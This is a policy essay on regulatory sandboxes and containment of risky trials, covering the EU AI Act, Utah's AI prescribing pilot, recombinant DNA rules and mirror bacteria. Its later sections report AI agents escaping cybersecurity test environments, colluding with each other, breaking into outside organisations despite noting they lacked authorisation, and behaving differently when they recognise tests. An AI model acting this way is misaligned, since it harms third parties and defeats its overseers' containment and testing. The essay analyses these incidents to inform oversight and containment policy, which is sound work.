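The firm stays liable for damage because the state can give up only what belongs to it. The government collects fines, so it can waive them in return for information, but compensation belongs to the patient whom the software sent to the back of the queue. If the law cancelled that compensation, injured patients would bear the cost of the start-up's experiment. Liability also gives the firm a reason to be careful about matters that the regulator didn't think to include in the plan.

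The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports the criticism that this liability may deter developers from joining, and it probably will deter some. But the public should seldom want a trial that is worthwhile for the firm only if the people it injures bear the cost.

The protection from fines is also currently worth less than it seems. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products to 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Until those dates, authorities have no fines to waive for most of these duties, so a sandbox can mainly offer guidance.

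Article 59 also lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if the system serves an important public interest such as health. They must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. In the CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a note based on a workshop of regulators, lawyers and researchers, contributors warn that this could become a loophole. They want authorities to record which alternatives, such as synthetic data, the firm tried and why these were inadequate.

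#### Safeguards for the people affected

If the start-up wants to test its software in a working hospital, Article 58 requires the authority and the start-up to agree on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lets them decide what those safeguards are.

Oddly, the Act is more specific about tests outside a sandbox. Under Articles 60 and 61, a company that tests a high-risk system on its own must usually obtain informed consent and let people withdraw at any time. The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by six more. The company must also ensure that someone can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In the hospital, a nurse would see the software's ranking and be able to overrule it before anyone waits too long.

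The difference presumably exists because a sandbox has a supervisor who can tailor the safeguards. But a supervisor who wants the trial to go ahead may agree to weak ones. A treaty could set a list like the one in Article 60 as the minimum everywhere and let supervisors add to it.

#### Stopping a trial

WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains that authorities can suspend a test or expel a participant, temporarily or permanently, when they find a significant risk that no measure can effectively reduce. The draft adds two grounds, a breach of the plan and a reasoned request from the firm. According to newmoney, the final act says authorities must suspend a trial if serious and irreparable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights emerge. They must also report the suspension and the reasons for it without undue delay to the AI Office,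 the Commission department that oversees the most powerful models.

These provisions leave the decision to an official during the trial, when the firm will be arguing that one more safeguard would solve the problem. Clinical researchers often avoid that argument by setting a stopping rule beforehand. The hospital plan could, for example, end the test if the software ranks two critically ill patients as non-urgent. Even a late stop would help somewhat here, because the hospital could return to its old method the same day.

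#### The exit report and the AI Office

Under the draft, the authority has two months after the trial to give the firm an exit report. The report describes the legal questions that arose, how the authority and the firm resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. The firm also receives written proof of what it did in the sandbox. Neither document certifies that the software complies with the Act, but the officials and private bodies that later check the product should take both into account, which may speed up certification.

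The AI Office learns about the sandboxes' lessons mainly through annual reports. Each authority must send one to the Office and to the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, starting a year after its sandbox opens. The reports cover good practices, incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible changes to the Act, so the Commission can use them in its scheduled evaluations of the law.

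The exit report is the weak point because, under Article 57, the Commission may read it only if the firm agrees, and publishing it also requires the firm's consent. A firm whose trial went badly has good reason to refuse. However, under the draft, authorities may publish key findings that are not confidential, and information is presumed open unless the firm marked it confidential in the plan.

The CybeRights note treats failure cases as central to what a sandbox should produce, but exit reports from willing firms would include too few of them. A treaty could fix this by requiring firms to disclose incidents and failed tests to the international reviewers as a condition of entry. Trade secrets could be left out of the published version.

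### Where the EU's sandboxes stand

The Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox. In the summer of 2025, only Spain had a fully working one and 16 states had announced no plans, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by the German trade site digital-magazin.de. By May 2026, still only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. That month the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to move the deadline.

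The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change law, and the new deadline is 2 August 2027. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the same law authorises the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller firms. The sandbox would mainly cover systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under the original proposal, as the law firm CMS describes it, the Office would have run this sandbox from 2028. The preamble to the implementing act says only that the Office may establish one.

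Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, attributes the member states' difficulties to problems with capacity, coordination and making sandboxes attractive to companies. The EU's timetable added to the difficulty, since the common rules came out three months after the original deadline for states to have their sandboxes running.

On 4 December 2026 the Council also agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in every field (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*). Under these principles, a sandbox should have clear entry conditions, an exit strategy, and procedures to end experiments that fail or could cause harm. It may also suspend particular legal requirements for a time, which goes further than lifting fines. The principles are not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National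 Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

A treaty with national sandboxes would share a problem with the EU. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities will have more money and staff than others, and that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. The EU's AI Act strengthens that incentive by giving participation in one country's sandbox the same legal effects in all the others. This mutual recognition saves firms from repeating trials, but the weakest supervisor then sets the standard for everyone. The implementing act requires common selection criteria and templates, which partly address the problem. A treaty among rival states would also need someone to inspect the supervisors. The Council of Europe's AI convention encourages states to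 allow controlled testing but doesn't set out rules this detailed.

### Utah's staged loosening

The EU's rules cover entry and exit in detail but give little guidance on how supervision should change during a trial. A pilot in Utah shows one way to adjust it. On 5 October 2026, with the state's approval, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications used for chronic conditions, so the state was extending an earlier permission.

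The sandbox limits what the system can do and how far it acts alone. The system may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, which excludes isotretinoin capsules, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The limit on acting alone loosens in stages.

| Patients | What the physician does | What can happen to a wrong prescription | What a record with no serious errors would show |
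|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription beforehand | The physician can stop it | An error rate below about 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | The patient may start treatment before the correction | An error rate below about 0.6% |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | It may go unnoticed | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column uses the standard rule of thumb that if *n* independent cases produce no errors, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. The first stage alone would therefore prove fairly little. A system that made a serious mistake with 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 without one, and a less than 1% chance of getting through all 500.

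The order of the stages makes sense because each one accepts a little more harm only after the previous one has made that harm less likely. In the final stage, errors can persist for a while. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, the chance of finding at least one error would be 18% in one week and about 87% over ten weeks. That delay is tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that could kill someone in a day.

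Patient count alone is a poor condition for relaxing supervision, since it rises whether or not the reviewers are finding mistakes. A drafter who borrows the scheme should add a maximum error rate for each stage and a rule that sends the system back a stage if it exceeds that rate. The system should also return to the first stage when the developer replaces the underlying model, because results from the first 500 patients are weak evidence about a different model.

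### What financial sandboxes achieved

AI sandboxes are too new to have produced much evidence, so most evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The best-known study is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues. It compares firms that had entered the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority with similar firms that had not, which was possible because the regulator admitted firms in successive groups. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

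These gains are real for the firms, but their cause is less clear. Investors may have learned something true about the products from the regulator's examination, or they may have treated admission as an endorsement, a possibility that Allen notes the study does not rule out. The FCA's rejections may also have made it harder for other firms to raise money, in which case part of the 15% would be funding shifted from rejected firms to admitted ones.

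Cornelli and colleagues caution that their results do not show that sandboxes make society better off. Sandboxes cost public money, and helping young firms raise capital is only one of several aims. To measure effects on the public, a study would need to compare other outcomes, such as customers' losses, complaints and prices, in markets with and without a sandbox.

#### One test in several countries

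The closest thing to an international sandbox so far did much worse than the FCA's first round, as the table shows. In October 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Each applicant had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to operate.

| | Applications | Accepted | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
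| FCA, first round | 69 | 24 (35%) | 18 (26%) |
| Cross-border trial | 38 | 9 (24%) | 2 (5%) |

The network has not run a second round. The percentages are rough because there were so few firms, and the applicants may have differed in quality. But separate criteria make this kind of result likely. If regulators each accepted 35% of applicants and decided independently, only about 12% of applicants would satisfy two regulators, and about 4% would satisfy three.

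A treaty meant to enable cross-border trials should have one application, one set of criteria and one lead authority, with the other states free to object on stated grounds. The EU is attempting this through joint sandboxes and mutual recognition, but its members already share a law on AI. States without such a law in common would find it harder.

### Whether regulators learn from sandboxes

The case for sandboxes in a precautionary treaty depends on what regulators learn from them, and Allen, who reviewed ten years of financial sandboxes, is sceptical. Firms volunteer, so regulators learn nothing about companies that designed their products to comply from the start, or about those that claim the law doesn't apply to them. Authorities choose among the volunteers, often without clear criteria. For a treaty, the missing companies matter most, because a developer that cuts corners has little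 reason to volunteer for supervision.

Allen's next objection is regulatory capture, in which officials come to put an industry's interests ahead of the public's. Even without corruption, a regulator who gets most of its information about a complicated product from the company that makes it will tend to adopt the company's view. In a sandbox the regulator has also picked the firm and looks bad if the firm fails, so it may become a "cheerleader" and be slow to share bad news with regulators elsewhere. Article 57 of the AI Act adds to this pressure because it requires authorities to use their discretion in sandbox projects "with the objective of supporting innovation", as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

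Regulators may also have cheaper ways to learn. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on inclusive finance, which Allen cites, found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. An office that answers firms' questions often worked as well as a sandbox. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had seriously underestimated the cost of running a sandbox.

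Supporters reply that some legal requirements become clear only in use. The AI Act requires human oversight and "representative" training data, for example, and the CybeRights note argues that only practice can establish what such phrases mean. It describes a national pilot in which telecommunications, data protection and innovation authorities worked together. The pilot was useful mainly because it exposed places where the laws overlapped or conflicted. Spain's early sandbox also led the Spanish authority to publish guidelines on the Act in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

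This is good evidence that sandboxes help regulators write clearer rules, but not that they help regulators discover unknown dangers, which is what a precautionary treaty needs most. The research closest to that question is discouraging. The law professor Doug Sarro, whose work Allen summarises, studied how Canadian regulators handled cryptocurrency trading platforms in sandboxes. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. They also kept using the special sandbox rules long after the platforms had nominally left. The study covers one country and one industry, but it suggests that a supervised trial doesn't by itself make anyone look for unfamiliar problems.

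Allen also doubts that generative AI brings enough public benefit to justify relaxing any rules. That argument relies on mistakes that models made in 2024 and early 2025, and it is less convincing now than the rest of Allen's case.

Several of the other faults have remedies. One contributor to the CybeRights note points out that a sandbox usually lacks a research question or a method that would give reproducible results. The contributor asks for applications that name the problem the trial is meant to illuminate, officials with the expertise, time and independence to investigate it, and policymakers prepared to act on the lessons. A treaty could also bar the officials who admit a firm from judging its results, and require that reviewers from another state see the incident reports. It could make participation mandatory for the riskiest developers, which would deal with the volunteer problem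 but turn the sandbox into a form of compulsory testing.

### Products with bounded harm

The FCA designed its sandbox for products that could harm only a limited number of people by a limited amount. If 100 customers each let an automated adviser invest £10,000, they cannot lose more than £1 million in total. The supervisor knows this before the trial begins and can require the firm to hold enough money or insurance to cover that loss. The same reasoning applies to a few hundred acne patients in Utah. It also applies fairly well to the triage software, where the harm can be fatal but stays within one hospital.

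Without that limit, the safeguards weaken. Liability is the clearest case. A firm with assets of €50 million that has a 1% chance of causing €1 billion of damage imposes an expected loss of €10 million on others. But it can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most €0.5 million, and any trial worth more than that will look attractive to it. Suspension also fails if the damage is done before anyone notices.

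A successful trial also provides little information about rare disasters. By the rule of thumb above, it would take about 3 million independent cases without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million per case. Some dangers would not appear even then, because they arise only when millions of people use a system or when someone sets out to misuse it, or because the system behaves differently under supervision.

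In the earlier worked example, suppose that a commercial sandbox catches only 10% of dangerous technologies instead of 80%, because the danger seldom appears in ordinary use. It also stops 10% of the safe ones, so a technology that passes still has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Deploying whatever passes would have an expected value of about −101, almost the same as deploying without a trial. In practice, the trial might be worse than none if governments took a pass as reassurance.

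Product sandboxes still have a place in a precautionary treaty. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, sectors where the possible damage is small should adopt a new technology early, and a sandbox is a practical way to do that. The trials would also show whether incident reports arrive on time and whether supervisors stop a trial when they should. A treaty body would want to know this before relying on either the reports or the supervisors for anything more dangerous.

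The authority would have to screen products before admitting them. It could ask for the worst realistic loss, who would bear it, whether the firm could pay for it, and how quickly the firm could withdraw the product. A product should not enter a commercial sandbox without credible answers, however innovative it is. For AI, capping the number of enrolled customers may not limit the harm at all. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and none of those organisations was a customer in a trial.

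## Keeping a dangerous experiment contained

A product that fails a sandbox's entry screening may still need testing, since theory alone seldom shows how dangerous it is. But a trial can cause the disaster it is meant to warn of. In the earlier worked example, regulators could accept up to about a 25% chance of this, but none once the possible loss roughly doubled. When the loss could be catastrophic, approval depends mainly on how well the trial can be contained.

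### Questions to settle before a trial

Whoever approves a trial should first ask whether any harm can spread beyond the site. A spilled chemical becomes diluted as it spreads, but an organism or program that copies itself can do more damage far from the laboratory than inside it.

The researchers can stop the trial only if they notice the problem in time and can still shut off its source. The crew off Cape Cod could cut the flow of sodium hydroxide when the water became too alkaline, but sterilising a flask does not kill bacteria that have already escaped.

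The approver should also ask whether a small trial would show the danger at all. If it would not, the trial adds risk but provides little information.

### Recombinant DNA and matched containment

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually grew this recombinant DNA in bacteria, and one fear was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus would escape and spread among people. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments, and leading laboratories did so.

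In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported the meeting's conclusion that most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers. It recommended that scientists build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment. In the table, hosts are the cells that receive the new DNA, and vectors are the pieces of DNA that carry it into them.

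| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Physical barriers | Biological barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as lab coats and prompt disinfection | None |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism that is unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets | Safer hosts and vectors as they become available |
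| Moderate | Could produce a significant cause of disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filters, and low air pressure so that air flows inward | Hosts and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Could produce a severe hazard to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and vectors that can grow only in the laboratory |

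Berg and colleagues expected biological barriers to contribute most to containment. Bacteria that cannot live outside a laboratory are much less dangerous if a technician spills them. The participants still wanted to defer some experiments because no available containment seemed good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 litres of an organism that could make something harmful.

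In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, for work with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A laboratory could make up for weaker containment of one kind with stronger containment of the other. For some experiments with primate DNA, it could choose either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

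A bacterial strain qualified for EK2 if no more than about one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory or pass on its new DNA. A 10-millilitre flask holds roughly 10 billion bacteria, so up to about 100 could survive if it all spilled. A 10-litre tank holds a thousand times as many, so up to about 100,000 could survive. The same strain can therefore be safe enough for a small experiment but not for a large one.

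Combining barriers helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If two barriers each fail independently once in 1,000 trials, they fail together once in a million. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 trials.

#### How the rules loosened

Berg and colleagues called their risk ratings interim. They wanted stricter protection at first and asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in nature. Specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that such experiments were very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened the guidelines in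 January 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

This is a good precedent for starting strictly and loosening later, but conditions were favourable. Scientists could study the main fear, that the organisms would survive outside the laboratory, without releasing any. NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants, although private companies followed them only voluntarily. The danger turned out to be small, so nobody knows whether the barriers would have contained a large one.

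### Why scientists advise against building mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, or chirality, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, but scientists have made mirror versions of some components, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

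In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria would probably evade many human, animal and plant immune defences, as well as the viruses that normally attack bacteria. They advised against creating such bacteria, even with engineered biological containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had earlier seen mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal.

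The Asilomar approach would work badly for mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect little protection from adjusting the rules as evidence arrives, because there are few reliable early warnings. Starting with a weakened strain would not solve this, because the work could show others how to build a hardier one.

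The last step, building a mirror cell, also offers little benefit. The hoped-for drugs need only mirror molecules, which cannot replicate. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates these molecules as low-risk. Scientists can also study how immune proteins respond to them without building a cell.

Scientists estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away. Because nobody can build it yet, a ban would have little downside if it left useful chemistry alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers doubt that it is wise to raise alarms and call for moratoriums so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva science foundation, argues for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks.

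Even a narrow ban has to apply early enough. A treaty that forbade only releasing a mirror organism, or growing it in large amounts, would apply only after the dangerous step of creating it. A US National Academies workshop on mirror biology considered how to govern the technical milestones leading to a self-sufficient mirror bacterium. A treaty could name one of these milestones as the point where work must stop.

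The rules in 2026 are still national and partial. In a policy of 20 July, the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy mostly does not restrict purely computational research, and stopping privately funded work would require legislation. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China on restraint and to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are. In October, the Straits Times article still called for global rules and for the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

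### AI agents that left their test environments

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, usually in simulated networks. They often switch off the normal safeguards to measure a model's full ability. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of these tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". Agents with separate tasks had found ways to communicate, and by pooling their work they achieved much more than any could have alone.

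The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, they did. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Meta and Google later disclosed incidents too, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

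#### Were these engineering failures?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI, according to the Reuters report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also blames avoidable security mistakes by the people who build these systems. Anthropic says its own incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures.

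That description fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, because the internet connection was on by mistake. It fits OpenAI's cases less well, because the models got past controls that were in place. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they might be acting without authorisation but carried on. OpenAI describes this behaviour as misaligned.

An engineering failure can still be catastrophic, but the remedy depends on the cause. If carelessness is the main problem, standards and inspections should prevent most incidents. If models can defeat competent defences, some tests should wait until containment improves. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment will take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster than computer security.

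#### The October open letter

On 13 October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on containment. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes its three recommendations. Organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of hacking should keep them off outside networks by default (air gapping). An international body should set standards for methods that allow more outside access. Organisations should also have to report containment failures to that body, which would record and eventually publish them.

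The signatories and LeCun disagree less than it might seem. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The signatories still consider voluntary commitments too weak. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House safety accord with no formal enforcement mechanism.

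The registry may be the letter's most useful proposal. A public monitor of AI incidents already exists, and OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) is one of its entries. But the monitor relies on published articles, so it misses incidents that nobody discloses. The organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems could not have reported them.

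Anthropic points out that air gapping makes tests less realistic, and wants a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk of internet access. A sealed test may underestimate what a model can do, and the model may more easily detect that it is being tested. A treaty could require isolation by default and allow a connection only after an outside inspector has checked the barriers. The companies might accept common rules for this. After the incidents, Anthropic called for "stronger, shared standards" for test environments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that Canada's AI minister has suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release.

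#### Does the EU's research exemption cover the tests?

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that definition does not fit an accidental escape well.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover models still under test. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during the test, but do apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said happened with Hugging Face.

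Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or possibly in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information, so whether they legally count as such a failure is still unresolved.

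Under the official's reading, the Commission could penalise a company after an escape but could not make it strengthen its barriers beforehand. A treaty can avoid this gap by making adequate containment a condition of the research exemption. A poorly contained test would then break the rules even if nothing escaped.

### What clean trials prove

A laboratory may cite its clean record as evidence that its experiments are safe. The 3/*n* rule of thumb, used above for the Utah pilot, gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence after *n* trials with no failures. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible *p* is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

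| Independent trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3 million | About one in a million |

Anthropic's figures show how little a short clean record proves. Six failures in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company would have a 99% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. In a million runs, it should expect about 43 failures. These estimates are rough because four of the six failures came from the same test scenario and so were not independent.

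Microbiologists can easily test a weakened strain in large numbers. To show that fewer than one cell in 100 million survives under given conditions, they need about 300 million cells, which fit in less than a millilitre of culture. An AI company can also run many tests cheaply, but running more of them helps only if the system behaves the same way outside the tests.

#### When the system behaves differently under test

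Suppose a model would act dangerously in 5% of real uses, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. It would fail only about one test in 2,000, so it would have about an 86% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If it did, the company would conclude that the failure rate was below about 1%, when in real use it was 5%. If the model recognised every test, no amount of testing would reveal the danger.

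A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. In Anthropic's incidents, the models mostly mistook real systems for part of the simulation. When signs appeared that the targets were real, the oldest of the three models continued anyway, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions because this was not a controlled comparison.

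#### When the harm appears only at scale

Small trials can also miss harms that come from many systems acting together, as OpenAI's agents did. Suppose any two agents running at the same time have a one-in-a-million chance of starting a harmful collaboration. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so even 300 trials with ten agents each would have only about a 1.3% chance of showing the problem. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so a single run would have about a 39% chance of showing it.

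One response is to increase the scale in steps. Finding no harm at one step should not count as proof that the next is safe, and containment should be strong enough for the larger trial before it begins. Berg and colleagues likewise wanted stricter containment for large experiments than for small ones of the same kind.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule, such as the one suggested earlier for the hospital trial, ends a trial as soon as someone observes a condition specified in advance. OpenAI's timeline shows why such a rule matters. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this activity was. The company repaired the faults it understood and restarted its hacking tests. Agents had regained internet access by 8 July, but OpenAI began stopping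 the tests only on 19 July, after a security alert. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of a problem. If OpenAI had been required to stop all work with the model after any unauthorised outside contact, it could have acted about seven weeks earlier.

The rule should end a trial at the first breach of containment. Near misses, such as a blocked attempt to reach the outside, may call for a numerical limit. Suppose one near miss per 1,000 runs is tolerable, and the rule stops a trial at the fourth near miss within 1,000 runs. The rule would wrongly stop a trial with the tolerable rate about 2% of the time, and would stop a trial with a true rate of five per 1,000 about 73% of the time. A lower limit would catch more bad trials but also interrupt more good ones.

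Someone must have the authority and the duty to apply the rule. Under the American policy of July 2026, federally funded researchers must halt at once if their work may meet its definition of dangerous research, which includes creating mirror organisms. They must notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy relies heavily on researchers to recognise a problem that would end their own project. A treaty could also give an outside monitor live access to the data and the power to stop the trial.

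The first mechanism for stopping a fast-moving system should be automatic. In one of Anthropic's incidents, malicious code from a test ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, so a daily review would have come too late. Ending a run after a fixed amount of work, or letting the model report that it cannot finish, would also help by giving it less reason to look for a way around the rules. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

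The plan should also require that, before work restarts, someone outside the project confirm that the researchers have found the cause, check whether the same fault affects other experiments, and test the repair. No restart procedure would help after an escape of mirror bacteria, so the stopping rule has to halt that work before anyone has a cell that can replicate.

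## Setting up the evidence review

Permits, trials and incident reports produce evidence, and somebody has to assess it before governments change a rule. The drafter has to settle what to ask the reviewers, who appoints them, what data they can demand, how much evidence is enough, whether they advise or decide, and how often they report. Two international bodies that already review the evidence on AI have had to make most of these choices, although neither serves a treaty.

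### The two international reviews of AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which described the evidence dilemma, is a United Nations body. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it, and its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and researchers.

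The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy states) each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed, and together they had full discretion over the content.

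| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Governments' role | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers |
| Evidence | Existing research | Existing research |
| Main reports | Yearly; preliminary report in July 2026 | January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Faster reports | Thematic briefs, the first in September 2026 | Updates in October and November 2025 |
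| Audience | Global Dialogue | AI summits, such as India's in February 2026 |
| Recommends policies? | No | No |

Both bodies describe fast progress and large gaps in knowledge. The United Nations report says the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel could not say how far AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, or how well existing AI rules work in practice. The second edition of the Safety Report found too little data to tell whether AI has helped cyberattackers or defenders more, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

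Agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, whose preliminary report cites the Safety Report for several of its claims. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, wants closer links between such efforts and argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that they have mostly worked in isolation. Closer links would reduce duplicated work, but a treaty body would still want at least one review that could catch the others' mistakes.

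### The question

The UN panel's question is so broad that its preliminary report covers farming, child safety and mistranslated medical advice. That breadth helps governments see the whole field, but a treaty body has to decide on particular rules. In the worked example, the decision depended on the chance of danger, the size of the loss, the share of dangers that a trial would detect, and the chance that the trial itself would cause the disaster. A treaty could have its reviewers estimate a range for each of these.

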